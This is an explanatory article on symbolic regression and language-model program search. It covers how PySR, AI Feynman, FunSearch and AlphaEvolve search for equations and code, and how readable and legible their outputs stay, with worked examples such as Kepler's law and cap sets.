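# Symbolic regression and program search: what readable equations and code cost in performance, and how legible they stay

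## What are symbolic regression and program search, and what makes an output readable?

Symbolic regression fits data by having a computer search for both the form of an equation and its constants. Program search applies the same idea to source code. It generates programs, runs each one on an automatic test, and keeps and alters those that score well. Both methods produce symbols that a person can read, whereas training a neural network for the same job produces numerical weights, possibly millions of them. Deep networks and large ensembles of decision trees are the usual examples of black-box models, whose workings nobody can follow by reading them.

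An equation has practical advantages over a list of weights. A person can use algebra to check whether it levels off, repeats or goes to infinity outside the range of the data, and can compare it with existing theory. Researchers have used symbolic regression in physics, biology, medicine, climate modelling, finance and engineering.

### Fitting constants and searching over formulas

Kepler's third law relates the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, its period P, to its distance from the Sun, D. The square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance, so that

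P = k × D^1.5

where k is a constant that depends on the units. Anyone who already has this formula can find k by ordinary regression: try values of k and keep the one that brings the formula closest to the observations. Kepler had no formula. He had thirty years of Tycho Brahe's naked-eye measurements, and he had to find out that the distance carries a power of 1.5 at all. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes this sort of work as symbolic regression done by hand. His other example is Planck's law of radiation, which began as a formula fitted to data and later helped to inspire quantum mechanics.

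To search over formulas, a computer must store them in a form it can cut up and rejoin. This is commonly an expression tree, which has operators at its branching points and variables and constants at its leaves. The tree for Kepler's law, k × D^1.5, has a multiplication sign at the top. One branch leads to the leaf k, and the other leads to a power operator with two leaves, D and 1.5. The tree has five nodes in total, two operators and three leaves.

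The usual measure of an equation's complexity is its node count, and the simplest equivalent for programs is the number of lines of code. Cranmer uses node count by default, and La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021) in effect do the same in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, which introduced a large public benchmark called SRBench. Node count is a crude measure because equivalent equations can have different counts. Kepler's law can also be written as k × √(D × D × D), which means exactly the same thing but has eight nodes.

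The number of possible trees grows very fast with size. If the only operators are addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and power, and every leaf is either D or a constant, there are 400 different trees with five nodes and about 336 trillion with twenty-one, not counting the different values each constant could take. Symbolic regression is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Practical programs therefore sample the space of formulas, with no guarantee that the sample includes the best one.

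### Scoring the candidates

Any such search needs an evaluator, a fixed piece of code that runs a candidate and gives it a score. For a sorting program the evaluator might check that the lists come out in order and then count the steps. For an equation it measures the error on the data, which researchers often report as R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is an observed value, ŷᵢ is the value the equation predicts, and ȳ is the mean of the observations. A perfect equation scores 1. An equation that always gives the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

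Three imaginary planets orbit at distances 1, 4 and 9, with periods of 2, 16 and 54. They obey Kepler's law exactly, with k = 2. The table lists five formulas that a search might try on this data, each with its best-fitting constants.

| Formula | Nodes | R² | Period at distance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 24 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| P = 5.63 × D | 3 | 0.954 | 563 |
| P = D^1.82 | 3 | 0.990 | about 4,400 |
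| P = 6.61 × D − 6.86 | 5 | 0.986 | about 654 |
| P = 2 × D^1.5 | 5 | 1 | 2,000 |

The best of these equations depends on how much accuracy an extra node must add to be worth including. Many programs leave that choice to the user by returning the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and complexity. Here the front consists of P = 24, P = D^1.82 and P = 2 × D^1.5. The straight line is excluded because P = D^1.82 is both shorter and more accurate.

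The last column shows why R² should be treated with caution. Three of the formulas have an R² above 0.98, yet their predictions at distance 100 differ by a factor of almost seven. The straight line even predicts a slightly negative period for the innermost planet. When researchers know which equation generated the data, they can use a stricter test called ground-truth recovery, which requires the search to find that equation or an algebraic rearrangement of it. Only the formula in the last row passes this test.

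### How an evolutionary search runs

Most symbolic regression programs and many program searches look for good candidates by imitating natural selection. The details vary by system, but the basic loop is short.

1. Create a population of candidates, often small random ones, and score each with the evaluator.
2. Draw a few members at random and compare their scores. The best of them usually wins this tournament, though many systems let a weaker one through now and then to keep the population varied.
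3. Copy the winner and change the copy. A mutation alters one part of it: the 1.5 in Kepler's tree might become 2, or the multiplication sign a plus. A crossover swaps branches between two parents. If k × D trades its leaf D for the branch D^1.5 from some other formula, the result is Kepler's law.
4. Put the new candidate into the population in place of an old or weak one, and go back to step 2.

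A single population can converge too early on a mediocre form, after which every tournament compares near-copies. Many systems therefore run several populations, called islands, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange a few members. If one island gets stuck, another may still be evolving a different form. This also suits large computers, since each processor can run its own island.

Nothing in this loop keeps the candidates short. A longer formula has more places to absorb the quirks of the data, and some of its branches may do nothing at all. Growth in size without a matching gain in performance is called bloat, and any rule that makes the search prefer smaller candidates is parsimony pressure. The traditional rule adds a charge for size to the error:

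total loss = prediction error + c × complexity

The user sets the constant c. If c is too low, the formulas get too long, and if it is too high, the search never gets past P = 24.

### From BACON to language models

The first programs of this kind used rules rather than evolution. Langley's *BACON* (1977) described a program that found simple laws like those of the early physicists, and he and his colleagues extended it through the 1980s. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) gives its three core rules. If two quantities rise together, the program defines their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it defines their product. If a quantity stays nearly constant, it proposes that as a law. On the three planets above, D and P rise together, so the first rule gives D/P, which is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.167. That falls as D rises, so the second rule gives D²/P, which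 is 0.5, 1 and 1.5. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them to get D³/P², which is 0.25 for every planet. It has reached Kepler's law in three steps. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that the program also found the ideal gas law. The program was helped by tidy data and a well-chosen pair of variables, and *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws* (Langley, Bradshaw and Simon, 1982) presented it as a model of how discoveries might happen, without claiming to retrace the history. People can do the same task, though not reliably. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 4 of 14 volunteers found Kepler's law from the planetary figures without knowing what the numbers stood for.

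BACON built its laws from a small set of ratios, products and straight lines. John Koza's book *Genetic Programming* (1992) replaced such hand-written rules with evolution. Koza evolved computer programs represented as trees and treated equations as programs, so symbolic regression and program search share an origin. Working scientists gained access to the method through Eureqa, a program that grew out of *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009). Schmidt and Lipson filmed a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, and searched for a quantity that its motion conserves. After about 30 hours on 32 processor cores, the search returned about ten equations of different sizes. Accuracy jumped at one point on the Pareto front and barely improved beyond it, and the equation at the jump was the pendulum's exact law of energy conservation.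 Eureqa later became a closed commercial product, and open-source tools such as PySR and AI Feynman took over much of its role in research. Program search has also changed since 2023, with language models replacing random mutation as the source of new code versions in Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve.

### Readable and legible

An output is readable if it consists of symbols that a person can read. Legibility is a stricter standard that depends on how fully a qualified person can say what the output does, why it works and how it will behave on new inputs.

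An experiment by Schmidt and Lipson gives a small example of the difference. They took sine and cosine away from the search and ran it on a simple pendulum. It returned a conserved quantity of the form

ω² + k₁θ² − k₂θ⁴

where θ is the pendulum's angle and ω is the speed at which the angle changes. Anyone with school algebra can read this and put numbers into it. But why a fourth power? And how far can the pendulum swing before the formula fails? The symbols give no hint. A physicist may recognise the opening terms of the series for the cosine, and will then know that the formula is an approximation for moderate swings. If the constants are those of the series, k₂ is one twelfth of k₁, and beyond about 140 degrees from the vertical the formula has the energy of height going down while the weight is still going up. A reader who misses the cosine gets no warning of this.

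So legibility depends partly on the reader, which a node count cannot capture. Cranmer points out that a formula containing a dilogarithm, a special function common in particle physics, may look ordinary to a particle physicist and very strange to someone who studies fluids. For this reason, he lets PySR users set how much complexity each operator adds. La Cava and colleagues, whose benchmark scores simplicity by size, call size only a proxy and warn that "a simple model may still be un-interpretable, or simply wrong". For example, P = D^1.82 is wrong even though it has only three nodes and an R² of 0.990. Its exponent depends on the units, and the best exponent would be 1.5 if the periods were measured in a unit twice as long.

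Even a correct equation needs interpreting. Schmidt and Lipson wrote that they still faced the challenge of "giving words to their meaning", because the search returned constants without units, each of which could stand for some mixture of masses and lengths. To interpret the constants, they simulated double pendulums with different masses and lengths, fitted the same equation to each, and ran a second search for formulas that linked the constants to the masses and lengths. It helped that physicists already knew the law of energy conservation, because nobody in a field without a theory could have recognised it in the list of ten.

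The origin of that law is also disputed. Schmidt and Lipson said that their algorithm found it without any prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, argue that this appears to be false. They prove that the scoring formula published for systems with more than two variables gives every candidate the same score, so it could not have guided a search. They then reconstruct the formula they believe the search used, and show that it encodes a consequence of either Hamilton's equations or Newton's second law, depending on the choice of a sign. The reconstruction is a conjecture, and it does not challenge the equation itself. If it is right, though, much of the physics was already in the evaluator, and understanding why the search produced this equation requires reading the evaluator too.

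Readable forms are attractive, but they have two possible drawbacks. They may perform worse than other models. Cranmer observes that the most insightful equation is often not the most accurate model available, and a neural network can represent functions that no short formula can. They may also become hard to read as they grow, since a five-node law is easy to understand but a search that runs for days may return something far longer. How much performance does restricting the search to readable forms sacrifice, and do the outputs stay legible as they get longer?

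## How do PySR and AI Feynman find an equation?

PySR and AI Feynman both take a table of numbers and return equations. PySR runs the evolutionary loop described above on many populations at once, with changes that keep the search from settling too early on one form. AI Feynman instead uses physical units and a neural network to split the problem into smaller ones, until each is simple enough to solve with a polynomial fit or a search through every short formula.

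### Tournaments in PySR

PySR is a Python package, and a library in the Julia language, SymbolicRegression.jl, does the searching. In Cranmer's paper the default is 40 populations of 1,000 expressions each. Today's defaults are far smaller. PySR's *API Reference* lists 31 populations of 27, so a search holds 837 expressions at a time instead of 40,000. Each population repeats a short cycle, given here with the current numbers:

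1. Draw 15 expressions at random and rank them by score.
2. Choose the best one with probability 0.982. If it misses out, give the second best the same chance, and so on down the ranking.
3. Copy the winner and mutate the copy, or occasionally cross two winners.
4. If annealing is on, use the rule explained below to accept or reject the mutation.
5. Put the new expression into the population in place of the oldest member.

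Each type of mutation has a weight that sets how often PySR tries it. PySR's *Migrating from v1 to v2* lists the version 1 weights. About half of the total goes to rotating the tree, which regroups the operators, for example turning a + (b × c) into (a + b) × c. Adding a node gets 29% and deleting one gets 10%. Changing a constant gets only 0.4%, because PySR mainly uses a numerical optimiser for that. Version 2 starts with new weights and adjusts them during the search according to which mutations succeed.

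The default settings give roughly three million mutations per run. That is tiny compared with the 336 trillion trees with twenty-one nodes counted earlier, so the choice of which trees to try matters a great deal.

Under PySR's rule in step 5, every expression is eventually removed, so a form survives only if its copies keep winning tournaments. Many other evolutionary programs remove the weakest member instead, so a formula that did well early can stay for the whole search and fill the population with near-copies of itself. PySR still keeps its best results, because it stores the best expression found at each complexity in a separate record called the hall of fame.

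### When PySR accepts a worse equation

A search sometimes has to pass through a worse equation to reach a better one. For the three imaginary planets in the previous section, the straight line k × D has an R² of 0.954. A search that starts there might reach k × D^1.5 by way of k × D³, but k × D³ has an R² of only 0.911, so a search that rejected every worse candidate would never take that route.

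Simulated annealing lets such steps through at first and then becomes stricter. It has a temperature T, which falls from 1 to 0 during a round of evolution, and a constant α that sets how tolerant the rule is. If a mutation changes the loss from L_old to L_new, PySR computes

p = exp(−(L_new − L_old) / (α × T))

Cranmer describes p as the probability of rejecting the mutation, but the limits he gives for α fit the probability of accepting it. He writes that a very large α amounts to ordinary tournament selection, and that an α close to zero rejects every mutation that makes the equation worse. Since p approaches 1 as α grows, if p were the chance of rejection, a very large α would reject every mutation and evolution would stop.

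The word "rejected" in the paper's text is a slip for "accepted", since the paper's pseudocode uses p as the chance of acceptance. SymbolicRegression.jl's *API* also defines the same expression as the probability of accepting a mutation, and adds that an infinite α is the same as no annealing. In version 2 of the software, the function that uses the annealing temperature is named mutation_acceptance_multiplier.

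With the default α of 3.17, a mutation that raises the loss by 0.5 has an 85% chance of acceptance at T = 1, 21% at T = 0.1, and practically zero at T = 0.01. A mutation that lowers the loss makes p greater than 1, so it always passes this test. Annealing is off by default in version 1 of PySR and on by default in version 2, which was still an alpha release in May 2026 (Cranmer, Ashok and colleagues, 2026, *MilesCranmer/PySR*).

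### Evolve, simplify, optimise

After each round of evolution, PySR simplifies the expressions in a population, fits their constants, and begins another round. Cranmer calls this the evolve-simplify-optimise loop.

PySR simplifies expressions only now and then, because simplifying after every mutation would keep them shorter but close off some routes to good equations. Cranmer's example is x·x − x·x, which a simplifier would immediately replace with 0. If PySR leaves it alone, the next mutation might change one x to y and produce x·x − x·y, which could fit the data. Starting from 0, the search would have to build all seven nodes again. Occasional simplification gives such expressions time to mutate, and still removes most of them before they take over.

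Fitting the constants matters because an equation with the correct form scores badly if its constants are wrong. Suppose evolution finds k × D^1.5 on the planetary data while k is still 1. Its R² is 0.45, so it loses any tournament against the straight line. With k = 2, its R² is 1. Random mutation could take a long time to make that change, especially when several constants have to change together.

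PySR therefore fits the constants with BFGS (Broyden-Fletcher-Goldfarb-Shanno), a standard optimisation method. BFGS measures the slope of the error, meaning how the error changes as each constant changes, and moves the constants in the direction that lowers it. It also compares the slopes from successive steps to estimate how the error surface curves, and uses that to decide how far to move. By default, PySR allows up to eight steps and tries two additional starting points. Fitting every expression in every round would be slow, so in the current settings each expression has a 14% chance of being fitted per round.

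A tutorial in the software's documentation, SymbolicRegression.jl's *Writing a Custom Plugin*, prints the populations from a short run, and they show how much redundancy the loop tolerates. The data has 100 rows and follows the rule y = cos(x₁) + x₂², a formula of six nodes. After five rounds, one population consists largely of copies of cos(x₃ − x₃), a four-node way of writing the number 1. Another has found the rule almost perfectly, with a loss below 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, but this candidate has 28 nodes:

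x₂·x₂ + cos((x₂·0.0445 + x₂)·0.0476 − x₁ + (x₂ + (x₂/(x₂ + 0.0445))·(−6.5 × 10⁻⁷)·x₂)·(−0.0498))

The constants are shortened here. The optimiser has tuned them so that the terms inside the cosine other than −x₁ add up to almost zero. Algebraic rules cannot remove these terms because the cancellation depends on the constants' numerical values, and PySR applies only a few simple rules anyway. A person who saw only this candidate could read every symbol and still miss the six-node rule inside it.

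That run also shows why the populations need to exchange members. The population full of cos(x₃ − x₃) had nothing from which to build a better expression. At the end of each round, PySR by default currently replaces about 6% of each population, or one or two of its 27 members, with copies of expressions from the hall of fame. Direct exchange between populations is much rarer, at about one member per hundred rounds, so a good formula from one population reaches the others mainly through the hall of fame.

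### Two penalties for size

PySR offers the fixed penalty from the previous section, which adds c × complexity to the error, but its default value of c is 0. It relies on an adaptive penalty instead:

total loss = prediction error × exp(frecency(complexity))

"Frecency" combines frequency and recency. The more expressions of a given complexity the search has recently held, the higher that complexity's frecency.

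Suppose a 5-node formula has an error of 0.10 and a 15-node formula has an error of 0.08. With a fixed penalty of c = 0.001 per node, the totals are 0.105 and 0.095, so the longer formula has the lower total. With c = 0.003, the totals are 0.115 and 0.125, so the shorter one does. The user has to guess a suitable c before seeing any results.

Under the adaptive penalty, the outcome depends on which formula sizes are common in the search. If most formulas have 15 nodes, the frecencies might be 0.1 for size 5 and 0.5 for size 15. The totals are then 0.111 for the shorter formula and 0.132 for the longer one, so the shorter one wins. If short formulas are more common and the two frecencies are swapped, the totals are 0.165 and 0.088, and the longer formula wins.

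The adaptive penalty favours equation sizes that the search has explored less, rather than short equations as such, so PySR keeps working on simple and complicated equations at the same time. This suits a program that returns a Pareto front, because the front needs a good candidate at every size. PySR applies the penalty both in tournaments and when deciding whether to accept a mutation.

PySR also sets a hard limit on an expression's complexity, which is 30 by default. Users can ban combinations they would find difficult to interpret, such as a cosine inside a sine, or allow only a single constant or variable as an exponent.

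### Choosing one equation from the front

PySR returns every equation on the front, but a user who asks for a prediction needs one of them. PySR chooses by means of a score, which measures how steeply the loss falls from one equation on the front to the next:

score = (ln L_previous − ln L) / (C − C_previous)

L is an equation's loss, C is its complexity, and "previous" refers to the next simpler equation on the front. Because the formula uses logarithms, it measures proportional improvement, so halving a loss of 0.02 counts as much as halving a loss of 20.

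PySR's default rule, "best", first discards every equation with a loss more than 1.5 times the lowest loss on the front. It then picks the remaining equation with the highest score.

The four candidates below are invented.

| Candidate | Complexity | Loss | On the Pareto front? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5.00 | Yes | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0.60 | Yes | 1.06 |
| C | 8 | 0.70 | No | none |
| D | 12 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.026 |

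Candidate C is not on the front because B is both simpler and more accurate. A has no simpler equation to improve on, so its score is 0. The lowest loss is D's 0.50, which puts the cut-off at 0.75 and removes A, leaving B and D. PySR returns B because its score is about forty times D's. D's loss is a sixth lower than B's, but D has seven more nodes.

The cut-off can exclude an equation that scores higher than the one PySR returns. If D's loss were 0.30, the limit would be 0.45 and B would no longer qualify. PySR would then return the 12-node equation, although B's score would still be much higher. Users can instead set PySR to choose by accuracy alone or by score alone.

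A high score is meant to identify the true equation, since the loss should drop sharply when the search reaches the right form. Schmidt and Lipson saw such a drop with their double pendulum. But according to the SymbolicRegression.jl documentation, the link is "very problem-dependent" and users should weigh other factors too. The 1.5 cutoff is a convention, and no theory requires the true equation to be that close to the most accurate one.

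### How AI Feynman shrinks a problem

Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) observe in *AI Feynman* that an arbitrary function of many variables is almost impossible to find, but that functions in physics are rarely arbitrary. These functions usually have consistent units, are often smooth, and tend to combine a few elementary operations. Many have symmetries or split into parts that share no variables. AI Feynman has a module for exploiting each property and tries the modules in turn.

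Dimensional analysis comes first. Both sides of a physical equation must have the same units, which rules out most formulas before any fitting begins. The program stores the units of each variable as five whole numbers, the powers of the metre, second, kilogram, kelvin and volt. A force, for example, is (1, −2, 1, 0, 0). The columns of a matrix M hold the units of the inputs, and a vector b holds the units of the output. The program then solves two problems in linear algebra:

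M p = b and M U = 0

The solution p gives a product of powers of the inputs that has the same units as the output, and the program divides the output by this product. Each column of U gives a product of powers of the inputs in which all units cancel. These unitless products become the new variables, and there are usually fewer of them than there were original inputs.

Sometimes the units determine the whole equation except for a constant factor. The energy of a stretched spring is ½kx², where k is the stiffness and x the extension. The only product of powers of k and x with the units of energy is kx², so only the number ½ remains to be found.

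If variables remain, the program fits polynomials of degree 0 to 4. It finds the coefficients by solving a system of linear equations, which is fast, and stops if the error falls below a threshold.

The program then searches by brute force. It writes formulas as strings of symbols and tests every valid string of length 1, then length 2, and so on. It uses reverse Polish notation, which puts each operator after its inputs and so needs no brackets. For example, x + y becomes xy+. The momentum of a fast-moving particle, mv/√(1 − v²/c²), takes 14 symbols. With 15 symbols to choose from, there are about 3 × 10¹⁶ strings of that length, counting invalid ones. Dimensional analysis can replace v and c with their ratio u and divide out mv, which leaves 1/√(1 − u²). This takes 7 symbols, and only about 170 million strings have that length.

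Several strings may fit well enough, and the program chooses between them by description length:

DL = log₂ N + λ × log₂ max(1, ε / 10⁻¹⁵)

N is the formula's position in the list of strings tried, and ε is its error. The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the formula, so it acts as a complexity penalty. The second term grows with the error. Udrescu and Tegmark set λ to the square root of the number of data points to favour simpler formulas, but the preference is still mild. With 100,000 data points, λ is 316, and a formula a trillion places further down the list can score better if its error is 9% smaller.

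### Testing for structure with a neural network

Many problems are still too large after these steps, and AI Feynman then looks for hidden structure. To check whether a function f depends only on the difference between x₁ and x₂, one can add the same amount a to both and see whether the output changes:

f(x₁ + a, x₂ + a) = f(x₁, x₂)

The data table almost never contains both points, so AI Feynman trains a neural network with six hidden layers to predict the output from the inputs, then evaluates the network at whatever points it needs. If the equality holds to within seven times the network's error, the program replaces x₁ and x₂ with the single variable x₂ − x₁. It runs similar tests for sums, products and ratios on every pair of variables.

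It also tests whether the function is separable. A function that is a product of one part in x₁ and another in x₂ satisfies

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) × f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂)

for any constants c₁ and c₂ that do not make the denominator zero. The function x₁ + x₂ fails this test. With both constants equal to 1 and both variables equal to 3, the left side is 6 and the right side is 8. AI Feynman sets the constants to the average values of the variables and checks the equality on every row of the table, with a tolerance of ten times the network's error. A similar test, with addition and subtraction in place of multiplication and division, finds functions that are sums of separate parts.

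When a test succeeds, the program is left with one or two new problems with fewer variables, and it runs the whole method recursively on each. If it finds an equation for the first part of a separable function, it divides the original data by that equation, so the second part need not depend on the network's approximation.

The program also uses some less systematic tricks. It may set two variables equal and solve the simpler problem that results, or apply a function such as a square, a logarithm or a reciprocal to the output before trying again. For example, the formula for the distance between two points contains a square root, but squaring it gives a polynomial.

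The network is a black-box model that AI Feynman uses to test the data for properties such as symmetry, and no part of it appears in the final equation. The tolerances for these tests are multiples of the network's error, so a poorly trained network makes it harder to tell a real symmetry from an approximate one.

### Newton's law of gravitation, step by step

Udrescu and Tegmark illustrate the whole process with the gravitational force between two masses:

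F = G m₁ m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²]

The program receives a table with F and nine inputs: the gravitational constant G, the two masses and the six coordinates.

Dimensional analysis reduces the nine inputs to six. The new variables are the mass ratio a = m₂/m₁ and five coordinates in units of x₁, namely b = x₂/x₁, c = y₂/x₁, d = y₁/x₁, e = z₂/x₁ and f = z₁/x₁. The program divides the force by G m₁²/x₁², which has the units of force. The unknown function is now

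a / [(b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²]

although the program does not know this yet.

The program then uses the neural network to find two symmetries. Adding the same amount to c and d doesn't change the output, and neither does adding the same amount to e and f. The program therefore replaces c and d with g = c − d, and e and f with h = e − f, which leaves four variables.

Next, the separability test finds that the function is a product of one part that depends on a and another that depends on b, g and h. This splits the problem in two. A polynomial fit solves the first part immediately, because it is just a. The second part is not a polynomial, but its reciprocal is:

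(b − 1)² + g² + h²

The program tries the reciprocal as one of its standard transformations, and another polynomial fit solves the remaining part. Combining the pieces and restoring the original variables gives Newton's law. The program never has to search through nine-variable formulas, which would be infeasible.

The program needed about 100 minutes and around a million data points to find this equation, and it could cope with noise of only about one part in 100,000. It needed just 14 seconds and ten data points to find the formula for the mass of a fast-moving particle, which required only dimensional analysis and brute force.

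The data was also unusually helpful, because Udrescu and Tegmark generated it from the equation itself, with random values for every input, including G. Astronomers can't vary the gravitational constant, and Newton had no table of forces between pairs of masses at known positions. The example shows that the program can recover a known formula from such data, which is easier than finding the law from observations of the sky.

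### The second version, and what the user must supply

The first version of AI Feynman looked for exact formulas and was sensitive to noise. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) changed the goal to a Pareto front, like PySR's, and reports that the new version typically tolerates orders of magnitude more noise. The new version also tests candidate formulas statistically during the brute-force search, so it can drop bad ones early. A further extension handles probability distributions known only from samples.

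Version 2.0 also detects many more kinds of structure than the original, whose tests covered differences, sums, products and ratios. It can detect that two variables enter a formula only through some combination of them, even when that combination is unknown. It uses the neural network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. Suppose that x and y matter only through x² + y², while a third variable z acts separately. The output's rate of change with x, divided by its rate of change with y, is then x/y, whatever the value of z. If the ratio of the two gradients stays the same as z varies, x and y enter the formula only through a combination, and the program can look for that combination as a separate problem.

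Neither version of AI Feynman chooses the variables. A planet's orbit has a short equation in terms of its distance and angle measured from the Sun, but a far more complicated one when measured from the moving Earth. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) uses the program to look for the correction that astronomers make for the Moon's varying speed along its elliptical orbit. The study concludes that automated symbolic regression still depends on experts to prepare the data, and especially to choose the coordinate system. It also reports difficulty separating fundamental effects from noise and small disturbances to the orbit.

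PySR users also have to choose their variables, but PySR makes fewer assumptions about the equation. If the user supplies units, PySR can add a large penalty to any formula whose units do not match, but it also works without them. The equation does not have to be symmetric or separable. When it is, PySR cannot exploit that structure directly and relies on its evolutionary search to come across it.

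Some other programs build in expert knowledge more openly. *A Comparison of Recent Algorithms for Symbolic Regression to Genetic Programming* (2024) describes SciMED, which keeps a scientist involved during the search, and AI-Descartes, which uses mathematical optimisation to combine data with physical knowledge.

### Other strategies

Exhaustive search, which AI Feynman uses for small pieces, can also be used on its own. It guarantees the best formula up to a certain size, but the number of possible formulas grows so fast that the size has to be small. Another approach does most of the computation in advance. Researchers generate huge numbers of random equations, calculate a data table from each, and train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to recover the equation from the table. The network can then propose an equation for new data very quickly, though it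 may do badly on data unlike its training examples. More recent systems use general language models, which are trained on a great deal of scientific text and can use a written description of the problem. In LLM-SR, the model writes candidate equations as short programs with blanks for the constants, which a numerical optimiser fills in, and the best results go into the next prompt. LaSR keeps PySR's evolutionary search and adds a language model that describes in words what the best equations have in common, then uses those descriptions to guide some of the mutations. Successors such as DIGEST followed in 2026.

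## How do FunSearch and AlphaEvolve find a program?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve run the same kind of evolutionary loop as PySR, but they evolve source code, and a language model makes the changes. Randomly swapping one branch of an expression tree for another still leaves a formula, but random changes to ordinary source code usually break it. Earlier systems therefore relied on mutation rules that people designed for each problem. A language model trained on human code can make changes without such rules, and its changes tend to resemble those a programmer might try.

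### The function that FunSearch evolves

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Nature*) introduced FunSearch. The user supplies an evaluator, a fixed program called the skeleton, and a rough first version of one function that the skeleton calls. FunSearch rewrites only that function, so the language model cannot break the skeleton, which holds the routine code and what people already know about the problem's structure.

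The main example is the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of vectors with n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero. Sums wrap round at 3, so 1 + 2 = 0. For example, (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) add up to (3, 3), which wraps round to (0, 0), so a cap set can contain at most two of them. In the card game Set, each of the 81 cards is a vector with four entries (number, symbol, shading and colour), and a cap set is a layout that contains no set. The largest such layout has 20 cards.

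The problem is to find the largest cap set in n dimensions. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. With eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, far too many for a computer to try every combination.

FunSearch's skeleton builds a cap set greedily:

1. Call the priority function on every vector to get a number for each.
2. Add the vector with the highest number, unless it would sum to zero with two vectors already in the set.
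3. Repeat until no more vectors can go in.

Every priority function therefore produces a valid cap set, and only the size varies. The search starts from a function that gives all vectors the same priority. If ties go to whichever vector comes first in counting order, the skeleton collects exactly the vectors made of 0s and 1s, which number 8 in three dimensions and 256 in eight.

A better function for three dimensions takes one line. It gives priority 1 to any vector (x, y, z) in which z equals x² + y², with the arithmetic again wrapping at 3, and priority 0 to the rest. The skeleton now collects 9 vectors, which is the maximum. FunSearch has to find a good priority function for eight dimensions, where nobody knows the maximum.

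### How the search runs

The search keeps its programs on separate islands and repeats a short cycle:

1. Choose an island at random and draw two programs from it, favouring high scorers.
2. Write a prompt with the weaker function labelled version 0, the stronger one labelled version 1, and the first line of an empty version 2.
3. Have the language model write the body of version 2.
4. Run the new program on the test inputs, such as several values of n. Discard it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise store it on the same island with its scores.

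The prompt contains little about the problem itself. It lists versions of the function from lowest to highest score, so a natural continuation is a function that scores higher still. With two examples, the model can also combine ideas from both, as crossover does. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two examples worked better than one and that more than two added little.

FunSearch draws programs in two stages. It first groups together the programs on an island that have identical scores on every test input, then chooses a group i with score sᵢ with probability

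Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

T is a temperature that falls as the island fills up and then jumps back to its starting value, so each cycle moves from exploring widely to concentrating on the best programs. If two groups have scores of 480 and 490, the search is 2.7 times as likely to draw from the better group as from the other at a temperature of 10, and 148 times as likely at a temperature of 2.

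The second stage picks a program from the group, and shorter programs are more likely to be picked. This is a gentler form of parsimony pressure than PySR's penalty, because length never changes a program's score and only affects the choice between programs that perform equally well.

Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. A population stuck on a poor idea therefore lasts a few hours at most.

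FunSearch used Codey, a Google model for writing code, with no extra training on these problems. A run took about a million samples from it, typically with 15 copies of the model writing programs and 150 processors testing them. The team chose a fast model over a better one, and reports that the results did not depend much on which model they used.

### What FunSearch found about cap sets

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set with 512 vectors, beating the earlier record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. The priority function is short enough to print in a figure. Among other things, it checks whether a vector has the same entry at matching positions from the front and the back. The team used that symmetry to write out the whole set by hand.

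Mathematicians also want to know how fast cap sets grow with dimension. If a set in n dimensions has c members, its growth rate is the nth root of c, and products of the set with itself have the same rate in higher dimensions. The new set's rate is the eighth root of 512, or 2.181, which is lower than the 2.196 already given by the 112 vectors in six dimensions.

The record bound at the time was 2.2180, and it came from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. The team evolved a priority function for building these instead, and the best one raised the bound to 2.2184. They then read its code and noticed that it treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three. Rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. Restricting the search to sets with this kind of symmetry let the team work in up to 24 dimensions, and the bound rose to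 2.2202.

*X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) has since raised FunSearch's lower bound to 2.2203 with another search based on language models. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) credits Naslund with 2.22175 and proves a bound above 2.2292. That improves on FunSearch's bound by about four times as much as FunSearch improved on the previous one. The best known upper bound is about 2.755, so the true rate could still be much higher.

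Hametner and Tyrrell (2026) show in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* that no single cap set can give the best possible growth rate through products alone. From any cap set, they can construct one in a higher dimension with a slightly better growth rate. The improvement would have changed the record of 2.2203 only in the 452nd decimal place.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

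*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025) describes a system that can evolve a whole file of several hundred lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch typically evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python. Users put markers around the blocks of code that may change, and the rest of the file acts as the skeleton.

AlphaEvolve's language model returns a list of edits, called a diff, because rewriting a long file for every small change would be wasteful. Each edit contains a passage from the current program and its replacement. In one example of evolving an image classifier, the model proposes a larger network and a different optimiser in the same diff. The prompt also contains much more information than FunSearch's. It can include the problem description, research papers, and earlier programs with their scores and output, and a second evolutionary process can improve its instructions.

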